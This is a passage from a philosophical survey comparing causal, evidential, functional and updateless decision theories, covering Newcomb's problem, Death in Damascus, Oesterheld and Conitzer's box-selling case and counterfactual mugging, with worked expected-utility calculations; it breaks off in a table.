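This does not help Suzie, however. If the past and the laws would have been the same whatever she did, P keeps its weight and Bet 1 still scores higher. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* therefore combines impossible worlds with the selective rule, which drops the outcomes the agent knows the laws forbid. The combination also gives a sensible result if a physicist tells Alice that L determines that she won't affirm it. Affirming L can then succeed only by breaking a law, so it scores 0, while denying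 L scores 0.05.

The paper also offers a way to avoid impossible worlds, which is to treat Alice's statement as a claim about this world in particular. If she had denied L, a miracle would have occurred in the resulting world, but it would still have been true that this world obeys L. Her denial would therefore have been false, and the scores are again 0.95 and 0.05.

This reading also needs the selective rule. Suppose someone offers you a bet that costs $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't. If you are 10% confident that you will take it, ordinary CDT with this reading scores taking it at 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 100 = $89. The selective rule scores taking it at −$10, the only result you could get by taking it.

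Someone might insist that Alice is betting on L itself, not on a claim about this world. The paper replies that she would then have no genuine decision, because which dependency hypothesis holds could vary with her choice. This reply is uncomfortably close to Joyce's response to Suzie's bet, which Sandgren and Williamson reject. It also seems wrong to tell a scientist that decision theory can't advise her on affirming a theory until she specifies which world she means.

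### Counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking

Gallow gets similar results without impossible worlds. He rejects a principle Dorr wanted to keep, that if two things would each have been true, whatever follows from both would have been true too. He accepts that if you had chosen differently, the past and the laws would each have been the same, but he doesn't accept the absurd conclusion that you would have chosen the same.

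He evaluates counterfactuals with causal models. A model lists some variables and has equations that say how they influence one another. For the bet on a miracle, let A be 1 if the agent takes bet a and 0 if she takes bet b, let M be 1 if there is a miracle and 0 if there isn't, and let W be her winnings in dollars:

W = 10 · A · (1 − M) + 11 · (1 − A) · M + (1 − A) · (1 − M)

If she takes bet a and there is no miracle, she wins $10. We can calculate what bet b would have paid by changing A to 0, holding fixed everything that A doesn't influence, and recalculating W. Since A doesn't influence M, there is still no miracle, and W is 1. CDT therefore recommends bet a. A second model, which replaces M with the initial state of the universe, yields the same recommendation for the bet on the past.

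The two models can't be combined, because Gallow requires every combination of values in a model to be possible, and it is impossible to have the same initial state, no miracle and a different choice. He has an independent reason for this requirement. Suppose a die lands on 5, and a model includes one variable for whether it landed high and another for whether it landed odd. The model would then imply either that if the die hadn't landed high it would still have landed odd, or that if it hadn't landed odd it would still have landed high, and both claims seem false.

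The drawback is that the theory gives no answer when someone bets on the past and the laws together. In Gallow's example, bet a pays $10 if the universe began in c and no miracle ever occurs, and nothing otherwise. Bet b pays $1 if that is so and $11 otherwise. Gallow doesn't think this is a counterexample to CDT, because even for someone who knows all the facts, it is unclear which bet is better. He points out that you can control a combination without controlling either part, so the agent might control the combination of the past and the laws even though she controls neither. If you leave a coin untossed, no choice of yours would have made it land heads, and none would have made it land tails, but tossing it would have made it land one way or the other.

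This is reasonable for a bet stated in terms of both the past and the laws. Suzie's bet is more awkward, because P is a claim about the past that somebody chose to match what she does. Gallow tests for influence by looking at worlds that are not too different from the actual one, and he leaves open whether these worlds contain small miracles or slightly different pasts. Either reading gives the same result for his own two bets, but not for Suzie's. If the worlds contain miracles, P has the same truth value in all of them, so her choice doesn't influence it and CDT recommends Bet 1. If they have slightly different pasts, P is true in every one where she lowers her hand and false in every one where she raises it, so her choice influences P and CDT recommends Bet 2. The second reading gives better advice, but it implies that she influences whether the ancient past was of a certain kind without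 influencing the ancient past itself.

### An average of evidential and causal scores

Kment thinks the agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, which includes the laws and, if nothing causes earlier events, the whole past. He calls these the unaffected facts. An option's real value is the value of the outcome in worlds where she takes it and all the unaffected facts are as they actually are. A better-informed version of herself, who knew all these facts, would value the option the same way. She doesn't know them, so she has to estimate the option's real value.

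If the unaffected facts rule an option out, there are no worlds where the agent takes it and those facts all hold. The option then has no real value, and the gap in Lewis's formula appears again. Counterfactual theories fill the gap with the closest worlds where she takes the option, even though some unaffected fact is different there. Kment objects that her better-informed self would know the option was ruled out and would assign it no value, so she has nothing to estimate. He proposes that she estimate the option's real value on the assumption that it has one. An option is open if it is compatible with all the unaffected facts together. U(A) is then the real value she expects A to have, given that A is open.

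The rule averages the evidential and causal scores. Let Det be the claim that the unaffected facts determine which option she takes.

- If Det is true, an option is open only if she takes it. Assuming that A is open is then the same as assuming that she takes A, which gives the evidential score.
- If Det is false in a choice between two options, both are open anyway. The assumption adds nothing, and she gets the ordinary causal score.

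Putting these together,

U(A) = C(Det | A is open) · V(A | Det) + C(not Det | A is open) · U_c(A | not Det)

where V(A | Det) is the evidential score worked out from her credences given Det, and U_c(A | not Det) is the causal score worked out from her credences given that Det is false. The weights are her credences on the assumption that A is open, which may differ from her plain credences in Det and its negation.

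Because Suzie is certain of Det, the evidential scores get all the weight, so Bet 1 scores −1 and Bet 2 scores 1. In the version with the coin, the rule gives the correct scores of 0.4 and 0.6.

Newcomb's problem needs more arithmetic. Suppose the agent is 50% confident of Det and, if Det is true, thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. She also thinks that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, whether or not Det is true. One-boxing is open if the facts determine that she takes one box, which has a credence of 0.25, or if they don't determine her choice, which has a credence of 0.5. The weight of Det is therefore 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, and it is the same for taking both boxes. The scores are

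U(one box) = 1/3 × 990,000 + 2/3 × 500,000 ≈ 663,333

U(both boxes) = 1/3 × 11,000 + 2/3 × 501,000 ≈ 337,667

Taking one box is better for her by a wide margin. The evidential part favours one box by $979,000 and the causal part favours both by only $1,000, so even a small weight on the evidential part makes one box the better choice. With these assumptions, taking both boxes is better only if her credence in Det is below about 0.2%. Kment presents his theory as a compromise that agrees with CDT when the agent is certain that nothing determines her act. On his theory, an agent who is any less certain should usually take one box.

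The theory gives the same kind of advice outside games with predictors. Suppose the smoker who believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer is also certain of determinism. His evidential scores were −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, and by Kment's rule these are his only scores. He should therefore abstain under that rule, although abstaining does nothing to remove the gene. Under the selective rule, he should smoke, because he doesn't know which outcomes the laws forbid. Someone who rejects EDT because of this case has little reason to accept it again on learning that the world is deterministic.

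Kment discusses a related objection, that a small change in the agent's beliefs seems to matter too much. Suppose she is certain that the unaffected facts give one of her options a chance of 99.99% but don't determine which she takes. One-boxing then scores 500,000 and two-boxing scores 501,000. If she instead becomes certain that those facts determine her choice, the scores change to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that assuming an option is open also has a much larger effect once she is certain that her choice is determined. Before, the assumption didn't affect her credence that the opaque box contains the million, but now assuming that one-boxing is open raises it from 50% to 99%. This explains why the scores change so much, but a critic will ask why she should make an assumption that has this effect.

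He also has to accept an unusual verdict about his example of Alice, who sees three blackboards and is certain that exactly one has a true message.

| Message | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true and determines that she denies L | 0.6 |
| L is true and determines that she affirms L | 0.1 |
| L is false, and her chance of affirming it is 1/7 | 0.3 |

Her credence in L is 0.7, whichever answer she gives. But affirming L is open only if the second or third message is true, so it scores 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. Denying L is open only if the first or third is true, so it scores 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. Kment concludes that she should deny L. He argues that affirming L is incompatible with the first message, and that her choice has no effect on the other two, so they should keep their original ratio of one to three. Yet among people in her position, 70% of those who affirm L say something true, and only 30% of those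 who deny it do. Readers who think she should say what she believes will see this as an objection to his view.

Kment also faces a difficulty about which propositions count as unaffected by a choice. If determinism is true, the laws together with yesterday's state of the universe are true in exactly the same worlds as the laws together with tomorrow's state. Kment needs the agent's choice to affect the second combination but not the first. He therefore has to distinguish propositions that are true in all the same worlds, which is impossible if a proposition is just a set of worlds.

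His rule still averages the values of possible worlds, so Elga's proof applies to it. In Elga's second case, H is more likely given that raising your hand is open to you than given that not raising it is. If H matters enough to you, the rule recommends raising your hand and so violates Two-box.

### Weights that differ between Elga's two cases

Fusco rejects Elga's assumption that a causal theorist must use the same weights in both of his cases. She treats the deterministic laws as a kind of predictor. As an agent deliberates, her confidence that she will take an option changes, and so do her credences about what the past and the laws determine. The payoffs in Elga's two cases differ, so the agent may expect to choose differently in each and therefore use different weights. Elga derives his contradiction by comparing weights across the two cases, so it no longer follows.

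The change can be large. Suppose you are 90% confident of D and think H has a 50% chance of being true if D is false. If you are 99% confident that you will raise your hand, your credence in H is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. If you are 1% confident that you will raise it, your credence in H is about 6%.

This change alone doesn't secure both of Elga's verdicts. If H has a weight of 94% in the first case whether or not you raise your hand, Elga's reasoning still applies, and affirming D cannot score higher than denying it. Anyone who wants affirming to score higher must let the weight of H differ between the two options in the first case, but not in the second, and explain why.

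McNamara would explain this by saying that counterfactuals depend on context. The man at the tenth-floor window can truly say in one conversation that he would have died if he had jumped, and in another that there would have been a net. McNamara thinks the usual form of CDT goes wrong because it ignores this, and defends a version in which the context of a decision helps settle which counterfactuals matter. Alice could then use a reading that keeps the laws fixed, while someone betting on how the universe began could use one that keeps the past fixed. Elga's proof doesn't apply to this version, because it assumes a single rule for getting weights from credences.

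Much depends on how the context selects a reading. The natural rule of keeping fixed whatever the bet is about gives the wrong result for Suzie. P is about the past, and if she keeps the past fixed, she takes Bet 1. She needs the reading that Alice uses, even though her bet looks more like the one on how the universe began. Joint bets on the past and the laws, which Elga raised against theories of this kind, are another difficulty.

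The table compares the advice for agents who are certain of determinism, except that Alice is only 95% confident of L.

| Proposal | Suzie's bet on the past | Newcomb's problem | Alice's choice about L | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with small miracles | Bet 1 | Both boxes | Deny | Recommends betting against laws the agent believes |
| CDT with backtracking | Bet 2 | Both boxes | Affirm | Can recommend betting against a past state the agent is certain of |
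| Sandgren and Williamson's selective rule, with small miracles | Bet 2 | Both boxes | Deny | Gives the wrong advice when the bet on the past also involves a coin |
| Selective rule with impossible worlds | Bet 2 | Both boxes | Affirm | Gives weight to contradictory worlds, and still fails with the coin |
| Selective rule with claims about this world | Bet 2 | Both boxes | Affirm | Gives no advice on some bets about laws, and still fails with the coin |
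| Gallow's causal models | Depends on which nearby worlds the theory uses | Both boxes | Affirm | Gives no advice on joint bets about the past and the laws |
| Kment's average | Bet 2 | One box | Affirm, unless her evidence is like that on the blackboards | Agrees with EDT whenever the agent is certain that her act is determined |
| CDT with McNamara's appeal to context | Bet 2, if the context keeps the laws fixed | Both boxes | Affirm, if the context keeps the laws fixed | Needs an account of which context a decision calls for |

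## Weights that change with the agent's expected choice

Causal decision theory gives a dependency hypothesis the same weight under every option, but the size of that weight can depend on what the agent expects to do. Her credence in a hypothesis K is an average over her options:

C(K) = Σ_A C(A) · C(K|A)

If taking an option is evidence for K, an agent becomes more confident of K as she becomes more confident that she will take that option. Fusco's reply to Elga relies on this dependence.

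In Newcomb's problem, changing the weights with the agent's expected choice doesn't change which option ranks higher. Let x be the agent's credence that she will take one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.98x. Both options' causal scores rise with x, but taking both boxes is always $1,000 better. In other problems, the ranking changes with x.

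### Death in Damascus

The best-known example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that their appointment had always been in Aleppo. Suppose the man knows that Death's appointment book lists one city and that he will die if and only if he is there. He also knows that the entry was written weeks ago, based on a reliable prediction of where he would be.

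Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. Let surviving be worth 100 to him and dying 0, and let x be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be waiting there is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x. The causal scores are

U(Aleppo) = 100 × (0.9 − 0.8x) = 90 − 80x

U(Damascus) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 10 + 80x

If he is sure he will stay in Damascus, Aleppo scores 90 and Damascus 10. If he is sure he will go to Aleppo, the scores are reversed. Each city's score falls as he becomes more confident that he will be there, and both score 50 when x is 0.5. EDT does not have this problem because its weights are already conditional on the option, so both cities have an evidential score of 10 whatever he expects to do.

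Philosophers call this decision instability. The armour case is the opposite, since buying the armour looked better the more you expected to buy it.

### Which credences to use

The simplest rule weights worlds by the credences the agent has when she starts to deliberate. If the man starts out 20% confident that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo scores 74 and Damascus 26, so he should go. But once he has decided to go, he has strong evidence that Death will be in Aleppo, and the same formula favours staying in Damascus.

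In 2007 Andy Egan used a case like this against CDT. Mary is considering shooting her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and doubts that she will go through with it. But she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion, which causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Suppose she is 80% confident that a shot would hit, given that she won't shoot, but only 10% confident given that she will. If s is her credence that she will shoot, her credence that a shot would hit is 0.8 − 0.7s, and

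U(shoot) = 10(0.8 − 0.7s) − 10(0.2 + 0.7s) = 6 − 14s

If she starts out 10% confident that she will shoot, shooting scores 4.6 and CDT recommends it. Egan thinks shooting is plainly irrational, because if she shoots she should expect to miss.

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, replies that Egan has applied advice based on Mary's first beliefs to a moment when she no longer holds them. CDT uses current credences. Once Mary expects to shoot, she expects to miss, so under CDT she should refrain, but once she expects to refrain, shooting looks better again. Armendt holds that each recommendation is right for the beliefs she has at the time, and that if something interrupts her, she should do whatever scores highest at that moment. This is a fair answer to Egan's argument, but it means that whether Mary should shoot can depend on when she is interrupted.

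Under a different rule, the agent keeps deliberating until her credences settle. In Brian Skyrms's version, she becomes more confident that she will take an option when it looks better than what she currently expects to get, then recalculates the scores with her new credences and repeats. In Damascus, small adjustments bring x to 0.5 from either side. Large ones can make x jump back and forth across 0.5, unless they shrink as the man keeps deliberating. Mary's credences settle when s is 3/7, or about 43%.

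At such an equilibrium the options tie, so the rule doesn't determine the choice. James Joyce argues that an agent should use all the free information she can get, including what her own deliberation reveals, and may then pick either option. Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person is always at equilibrium, and treats her final credences as a mixed act, in which each option has a certain probability. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that in many of these cases the proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's view. Armendt argues that no one has to reach equilibrium, because deliberating takes time, but he agrees that "just pick" is good practical advice.

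The tie is harder to accept if travelling makes the man worse off. Suppose the trip to Aleppo lowers his score by 10, whether or not he survives. Aleppo now scores 80 − 80x, and the equilibrium moves to x = 0.4375, where both cities score 45. He may still pick Aleppo. But 90% of people die whichever city they choose, and those who travel also lose the 10, so EDT scores Damascus at 10 and Aleppo at 0. A causal theorist will answer that at this equilibrium the man is 55% confident that Death is in Damascus, so he expects the better chance of surviving in Aleppo to make up for the journey.

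### Options that still look best once chosen

A third rule is to choose only a ratifiable option, meaning one that would still have the highest score if the agent were sure she was going to take it. Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to make EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where that is the only ratifiable option. Paul Weirich and William Harper adapted ratifiability to CDT. Neither the man in Damascus nor Mary has a ratifiable option. In the armour case both options are ratifiable, so the rule doesn't determine which to take.

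If the man can toss a coin whose result Death could not have predicted, tossing it is ratifiable. It also gives him a 50% chance of surviving, compared with 10% for people who simply choose a city. But Weirich imagines a Death who punishes anyone who randomises, and Armendt warns against claiming to solve a problem by adding an option to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Gallow and David Barnett for cases in which no option is ratifiable. To evaluate each of two options, the agent supposes she is sure she will take it and subtracts the other option's score from its score. She should take the option with the higher result. For Mary, shooting gets −8 − 0 = −8 and refraining gets 0 − 6 = −6, so she should refrain, as Egan thinks. The man who has to pay for his journey should stay in Damascus, because Damascus gets −70 and Aleppo gets −90.

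But this advice depends on the exact numbers. If Mary were 90% confident that a shot would hit given that she won't shoot, and 20% confident given that she will, shooting would get −6 and refraining −8. She should then shoot, although she would still expect to miss.

| Problem | Initial credences | Deliberating to equilibrium | Ratifiable options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
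| Death in Damascus | The city he thinks he is less likely to choose | Either city | None, unless he can toss a coin |
| Mary and the lesion, with the first set of numbers | Shoot if s starts below 43% | Either option | Neither shooting nor refraining |
| Armour | Buy if q starts above 48% | Buy if q starts above 48% | Both options |

Where the initial credences matter, two people with the same evidence about the predictor may get different advice because they began with different guesses about what they would choose. Deliberating to equilibrium removes that difference in the Damascus case but not in the armour case, where each person becomes more confident that she will do what she was already inclined to do.

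### Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes

The man in Damascus is in serious danger whatever he does. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an unstable problem in which the agent can instead walk away at no cost. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he cannot make his choice random to her.

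A box he buys contains money only if she made a mistake, which has a probability of 25%. Buying therefore has an evidential score of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so under EDT he should decline.

For the causal score, let p₁ be his credence that she predicted he would buy the first box, p₂ his credence that she predicted he would buy the second, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither.

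1. The first box contains money if she predicted the second box or neither, so its probability of containing money is p₀ + p₂.
2. By the same reasoning, the probability for the second box is p₀ + p₁.
3. The three credences add up to 1, so these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1.
4. At least one of the boxes therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more.
5. Buying that box has a causal score of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50.

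CDT therefore tells him to buy a box, expecting to gain at least 50 cents, and buyers lose 25 cents on average.

The gap comes from averaging over what he might do. Suppose he is at equilibrium, certain to buy one box and equally likely to buy either, and he is sure that she never expected him to decline. His credence that the first box contains money is 25% given that he buys it and 75% given that he buys the second, which averages 50%. CDT has him use this average when he evaluates buying the first box, although the 75% applies only if he buys the second. He therefore values each purchase at 50 cents, while expecting to lose 25 cents on whichever box he buys.

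Ratifiability doesn't help him either. If he is sure he will buy one box, the other box looks better. If he is sure he will decline, each box is at least 75% likely to contain money, so buying one has an expected value of at least $1.25.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he views that purchase as an outside observer would, so he expects to lose 25 cents. Under CDT, he should pay the 20 cents. He is now sure to lose money, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

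### How causal theorists can reply

Lewis said of Newcomb's problem that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. Elga (2020) gives causal theorists a similar reply in *Newcomb University*, a short play about a Professor Causey and some special electrical outlets. Each outlet scans Causey's brain as he approaches and predicts whether he will put his finger in it. If it predicts that he will, he gets a shock if he does and a slightly worse one if he doesn't. If it predicts that he won't, he gets no shock either way, and hears a pleasant melody if he touches it. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet has made, so Causey touches every outlet and always gets a shock, while visitors who leave the outlets alone get none. Elga notes that a causal theorist can say that every outcome available to someone like Causey involves a shock, so choosing the milder one is no embarrassment.

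The buyer can't give that reply, because he can keep his dollar whatever the seller predicted. But he can argue that at least one box always contains $3, since the seller never expects him to buy both. A friend who could see inside would therefore always tell him to buy a box. If he loses, his mistake was buying the wrong one. The same kind of reasoning supports taking both of Newcomb's boxes, but it is less useful here because it doesn't tell him which box to buy. Once he settles on one, he has evidence that it is empty.

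He might instead deny that the seller could predict him well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that she only needs to predict which box he will buy with slightly more than 50% accuracy. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can profit by putting between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box she expects him to leave. At 51% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.04. People are often that predictable. One rock-paper-scissors program reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

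Tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict would protect the buyer and earn him 50 cents on average. However, CDT never strictly prefers the toss. It rates the toss as equally good when the boxes tie, and some causal agents will break ties predictably, such as by alphabetical order. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees a coin toss. The toss would then lose money, so CDT would advise against it.

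The certain loss over two days is harder to excuse than CDT's change of advice in Newcomb's problem, where it tells an agent to commit herself in advance to taking one box and later to take both. There, the predictor studies the agent between the two choices, and she loses her influence over what he will find. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer disagrees with himself only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one. Following a policy chosen in advance would stop him from paying the 20 cents, but he would still buy a box if the seller offered only the boxes.

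A more promising repair gives the agent a set of credence functions instead of one. Suppose the buyer considers one function on which the first box is 25% likely to contain money and the second 75%, and another with these numbers reversed. He scores each option by its lowest expected value across these functions. Each box scores −$0.25 and declining scores $0, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is still $1,000 better on every function, so its lowest score is also higher. To apply this rule, we need an account of which functions belong in the set. An agent who always assumes the worst will also turn down many bets that most people would consider good.

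Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. Someone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes need not find it devastating, because he has already accepted that people who follow CDT can do worse on average. But the case does weaken his position, because he can no longer say that the better result was unavailable to him, and other people now have a reason to offer him such bets.

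EDT also gives an embarrassing result in Elga's play. Professor Evidentia prepares to give a visitor an electric shock for the visitor's own good. Last week, a machine tried to predict whether she would give the shock, and gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. The visitor remembers whether this happened and offers to tell her, but Evidentia covers her ears, because either answer would persuade her not to give the shock. Elga thinks the professors face essentially the same problem, and that the details of the stories mislead our intuitions about at least one of them.

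### Options the agent is certain not to take

EDT avoids instability because an agent's credence in an option cancels out when she conditions on it. But she can condition on an option only if her credence in it is above zero, so an option she is certain not to take has no evidential score.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that this is a serious problem for a deterministic agent who knows a great deal about herself. A sufficiently accurate description of her and her surroundings gives probability zero to every option except the one she will take, so EDT cannot compare that option with the others. Lewis's formula has the same problem, though versions of CDT that use counterfactuals or chances can avoid it.

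One remedy is to give the agent a little uncertainty about what she will do, but each option's score then depends on what would make her take it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent who will almost certainly take the worse of two options, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit her. Suppose the better option is worth 10, the worse one is worth 5, and the damage from the rays costs her 20. If she takes the better option, the rays must have hit her, so that option scores 10 − 20 = −10. The worse option scores 5, so she takes it, which confirms her belief that only cosmic rays could make her do otherwise. Making the rays less likely doesn't change either score.

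The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Imagine an agent who is certain to take both boxes unless something unusual happens. If only a random slip of the hand could make her take one box, and the predictor couldn't have foreseen it, the opaque box is just as likely to be empty when she slips. Taking one box then scores 10,000 and taking both scores 11,000. If she might instead have a change of heart that the predictor would have foreseen 99% of the time, taking one box scores 990,000. EDT can therefore recommend either option, depending on the source of an uncertainty that was added only to make the formula work.

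Another approach, which goes back to Karl Popper, treats conditional credence as basic instead of defining it by division. C(w|A) can then have a value even if C(A) is zero, but the agent's other credences no longer determine that value. Two people could be certain that they will take both boxes and agree about everything else that has any probability. On the supposition that they take only one box, one person could still have 1% credence that it is full, and the other 99%.

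Isaac Levi rejected the question because he held that an agent who is still deliberating has no credences about which option she will take, not even a credence of zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he therefore rejected both Jeffrey's evidential theory and Joyce's causal theory, which allow such credences. On his view, the man in Damascus could not calculate how likely Death is to be in Aleppo by averaging over his own options, and the evidential formula would have no value for its denominator, which is the agent's credence that she will take a given option.

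Joyce replies that CDT doesn't need credences about options, but that agents may have them. The usual way of measuring credences, by finding out what bets someone will accept, fails here because a bet on what you will do can give you a reason to do it. He also holds that an agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to her earlier evidence about them. She could then keep some credence in every option while she deliberates, even if her past behaviour strongly suggests she will choose a particular one. This gives EDT the nonzero credences it needs to calculate conditional probabilities, but it doesn't determine how likely the opaque box is to be full if she does something she has never done before.

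## Weighting by decision procedures and policies

EDT and CDT both score an agent's act at a particular time and place. Another family of theories scores the possible outputs of her decision procedure, the rule or computation that produces the act. If Newcomb's predictor made his forecast by running the same procedure, a different output would mean a different forecast as well as a different act. This reasoning applies even to an agent who has never taken just one box. If her procedure outputs "one box", the predictor will have found that output too, and the opaque box will be full.

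### Identical software twins

Suppose the agent is a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Somebody copies it, moves the copy light-years away, and gives both programs identical inputs. Each can cooperate, which sends $1,000,000 to the other program, or defect, which gives itself $1,000. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the same payoffs for two people who reason alike.

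Like Lewis's two prisoners who think alike, the programs face a Newcomb problem, so CDT recommends defecting and EDT recommends cooperating. But the programs can't choose differently unless a machine breaks down. If one program is 50% confident that the other will cooperate, CDT scores each option by giving half the weight to an outcome in which identical programs with identical inputs choose differently.

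A causal theorist can reply that everybody has to consider something impossible here, because if the program's code and inputs lead it to defect, it is also impossible for both copies to cooperate. That is true, but it doesn't show that the two impossibilities are equally relevant. The program doesn't yet know its own output, but it can be sure that the other program's output is the same.

The copies could also run at different times, say one on Monday and the other, with the same inputs, on Friday. If the Friday copy writes a sentence on a whiteboard, a sealed record of Monday's run will show the same sentence. The Friday copy can't change the record, any more than Dummett's father could undo a drowning, but one might say that it controls what the record has always contained.

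A more cautious description is that a single computation runs twice and its output determines what both programs do, without either program controlling the other. If someone uses a calculator on Monday to check whether 7 divides 1,331 and then places a bet, a person who does the same sum on Friday did not cause the bet. This description also suits people, who share much less with each other than the programs do. Two people may solve a simple game by the same short reasoning, yet draw quite different pictures. Likewise, a predictor may have run only the part of someone's reasoning that chooses between boxes. Both descriptions lead to the same weights, because neither puts any weight on outcomes in which the copies differ.

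A causal theorist can sometimes reach similar advice for a different reason. If Newcomb's predictor simulates her perfectly, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. Suppose she is 50% confident that she is, and wants the real person to be rich. Taking one box then has a 50% chance of causing the million to be there, an expected gain of $500,000, and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $500. This kind of uncertainty, which anthropic decision theory also deals with, doesn't help with the twins, because each twin cares only about its own money.

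### Setting the output of the procedure

Timeless decision theory turns the idea into a method. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) adds computations to causal graphs, which have a node for each relevant fact and arrows to whatever that fact directly influences. Functional decision theory (FDT), which he later developed with Nate Soares, also treats the agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function. In outline, the method works as follows.

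1. Draw a graph of the situation that includes a node for the agent's decision procedure.
2. Draw arrows from that node to her act and to everything else that depends on what the procedure outputs, such as a copy's act or a forecast.
3. Set the node to one of the possible outputs.
4. Recompute everything downstream of the node, including events that happened before the act, and leave the rest of the graph as it was.
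5. Work out the expected value, repeat these steps for the other outputs, and choose the output with the highest.

CDT can use the same kind of graph, but it sets the node for the act and cuts the arrows leading into it, so the forecast stays the same. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is downstream of the procedure, so setting the node for the procedure instead also affects the forecast. Taking one box then scores 990,000 and taking both scores 11,000, as under EDT.

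FDT differs from EDT when the correlation has some other source. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene causes both fatal throat abscesses and a habit of chewing gum, while the gum gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses and 99% of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Suppose 90% of chewers have the gene and 10% of other people do. Overall, about 81% of chewers die and about 20% of the others, so an evidential agent who applies these figures to herself won't chew. In the graph for FDT, the gene isn't downstream of the agent's decision procedure, so her credence that she has it is the same for both outputs. Chewing gum lowers her risk whatever that credence is, so under FDT she chews.

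Yudkowsky supports the distinction with a test that a causal theorist should accept. Before the predictor studied her, a causal agent would bind herself to take one box, but she would never bind herself to avoid gum, because no commitment could remove the gene. The test shows that the two problems differ before the forecast, but a causal theorist will say that this difference has disappeared by the time the agent faces the boxes.

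Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a relation that still holds at that point, which they call subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on that function. If one working calculator shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, another will too, even if it has a different design and is on the other side of the world. Similarly, the agent and an accurate model of her in the predictor's mind compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares also answer Lewis's complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality. They consider it unfair to reward a method of choosing, as a predictor would if he paid people for choosing options in alphabetical order. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what he expects people to choose, however they arrive at it.

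The difficulty is deciding which predictors compute the agent's function. Two predictors might each be right 99% of the time, one by modelling her reasoning and the other by checking for a gene that is common among one-boxers. FDT recommends taking one box with the first and both boxes with the second. An agent who doesn't know which she is facing can treat the possibility of a model as she would the possibility of backward causation. Let m be her credence that the forecast exactly follows her procedure, and assume that otherwise the boxes' contents don't depend on that procedure. Taking one box is then better when m is above 0.1%, the same threshold as for r earlier. But she still has to decide whether a rough model, or a guess based on her past remarks, counts as running her procedure.

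MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, suggest that FDT is a version of CDT with an unusual notion of cause. On the ordinary physical notion, changing what your program does doesn't affect the distant copy, whereas on the logical notion you change what the source code does wherever it runs. A causal theorist then has to explain why only the physical notion should guide choice, which is a new form of Price and Liu's question about "Click!"

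### Choosing a policy without updating

In everything so far, the agent has used what she knows when she chooses. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also drops that assumption. The agent considers policies, each of which assigns an option to every observation she might make. She scores a policy π by

U(π) = Σ_v C₀(v) · V(v, π)

Here v ranges over the ways the world might be apart from her policy, C₀(v) is the prior weight of v, and V(v, π) is the value of what happens in v if her procedure follows π. She then takes the action that the best policy assigns to what she has observed. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, describes the rule more simply as maximising unconditional expected utility. As in CDT, the weights are the same for every option, but unlike CDT's weights they also stay the same when she learns something.

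Counterfactual mugging shows the effect best. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, provided that he predicts you would have paid on tails. He tells you these rules and that the coin has landed tails.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Score before the toss | Score after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
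| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

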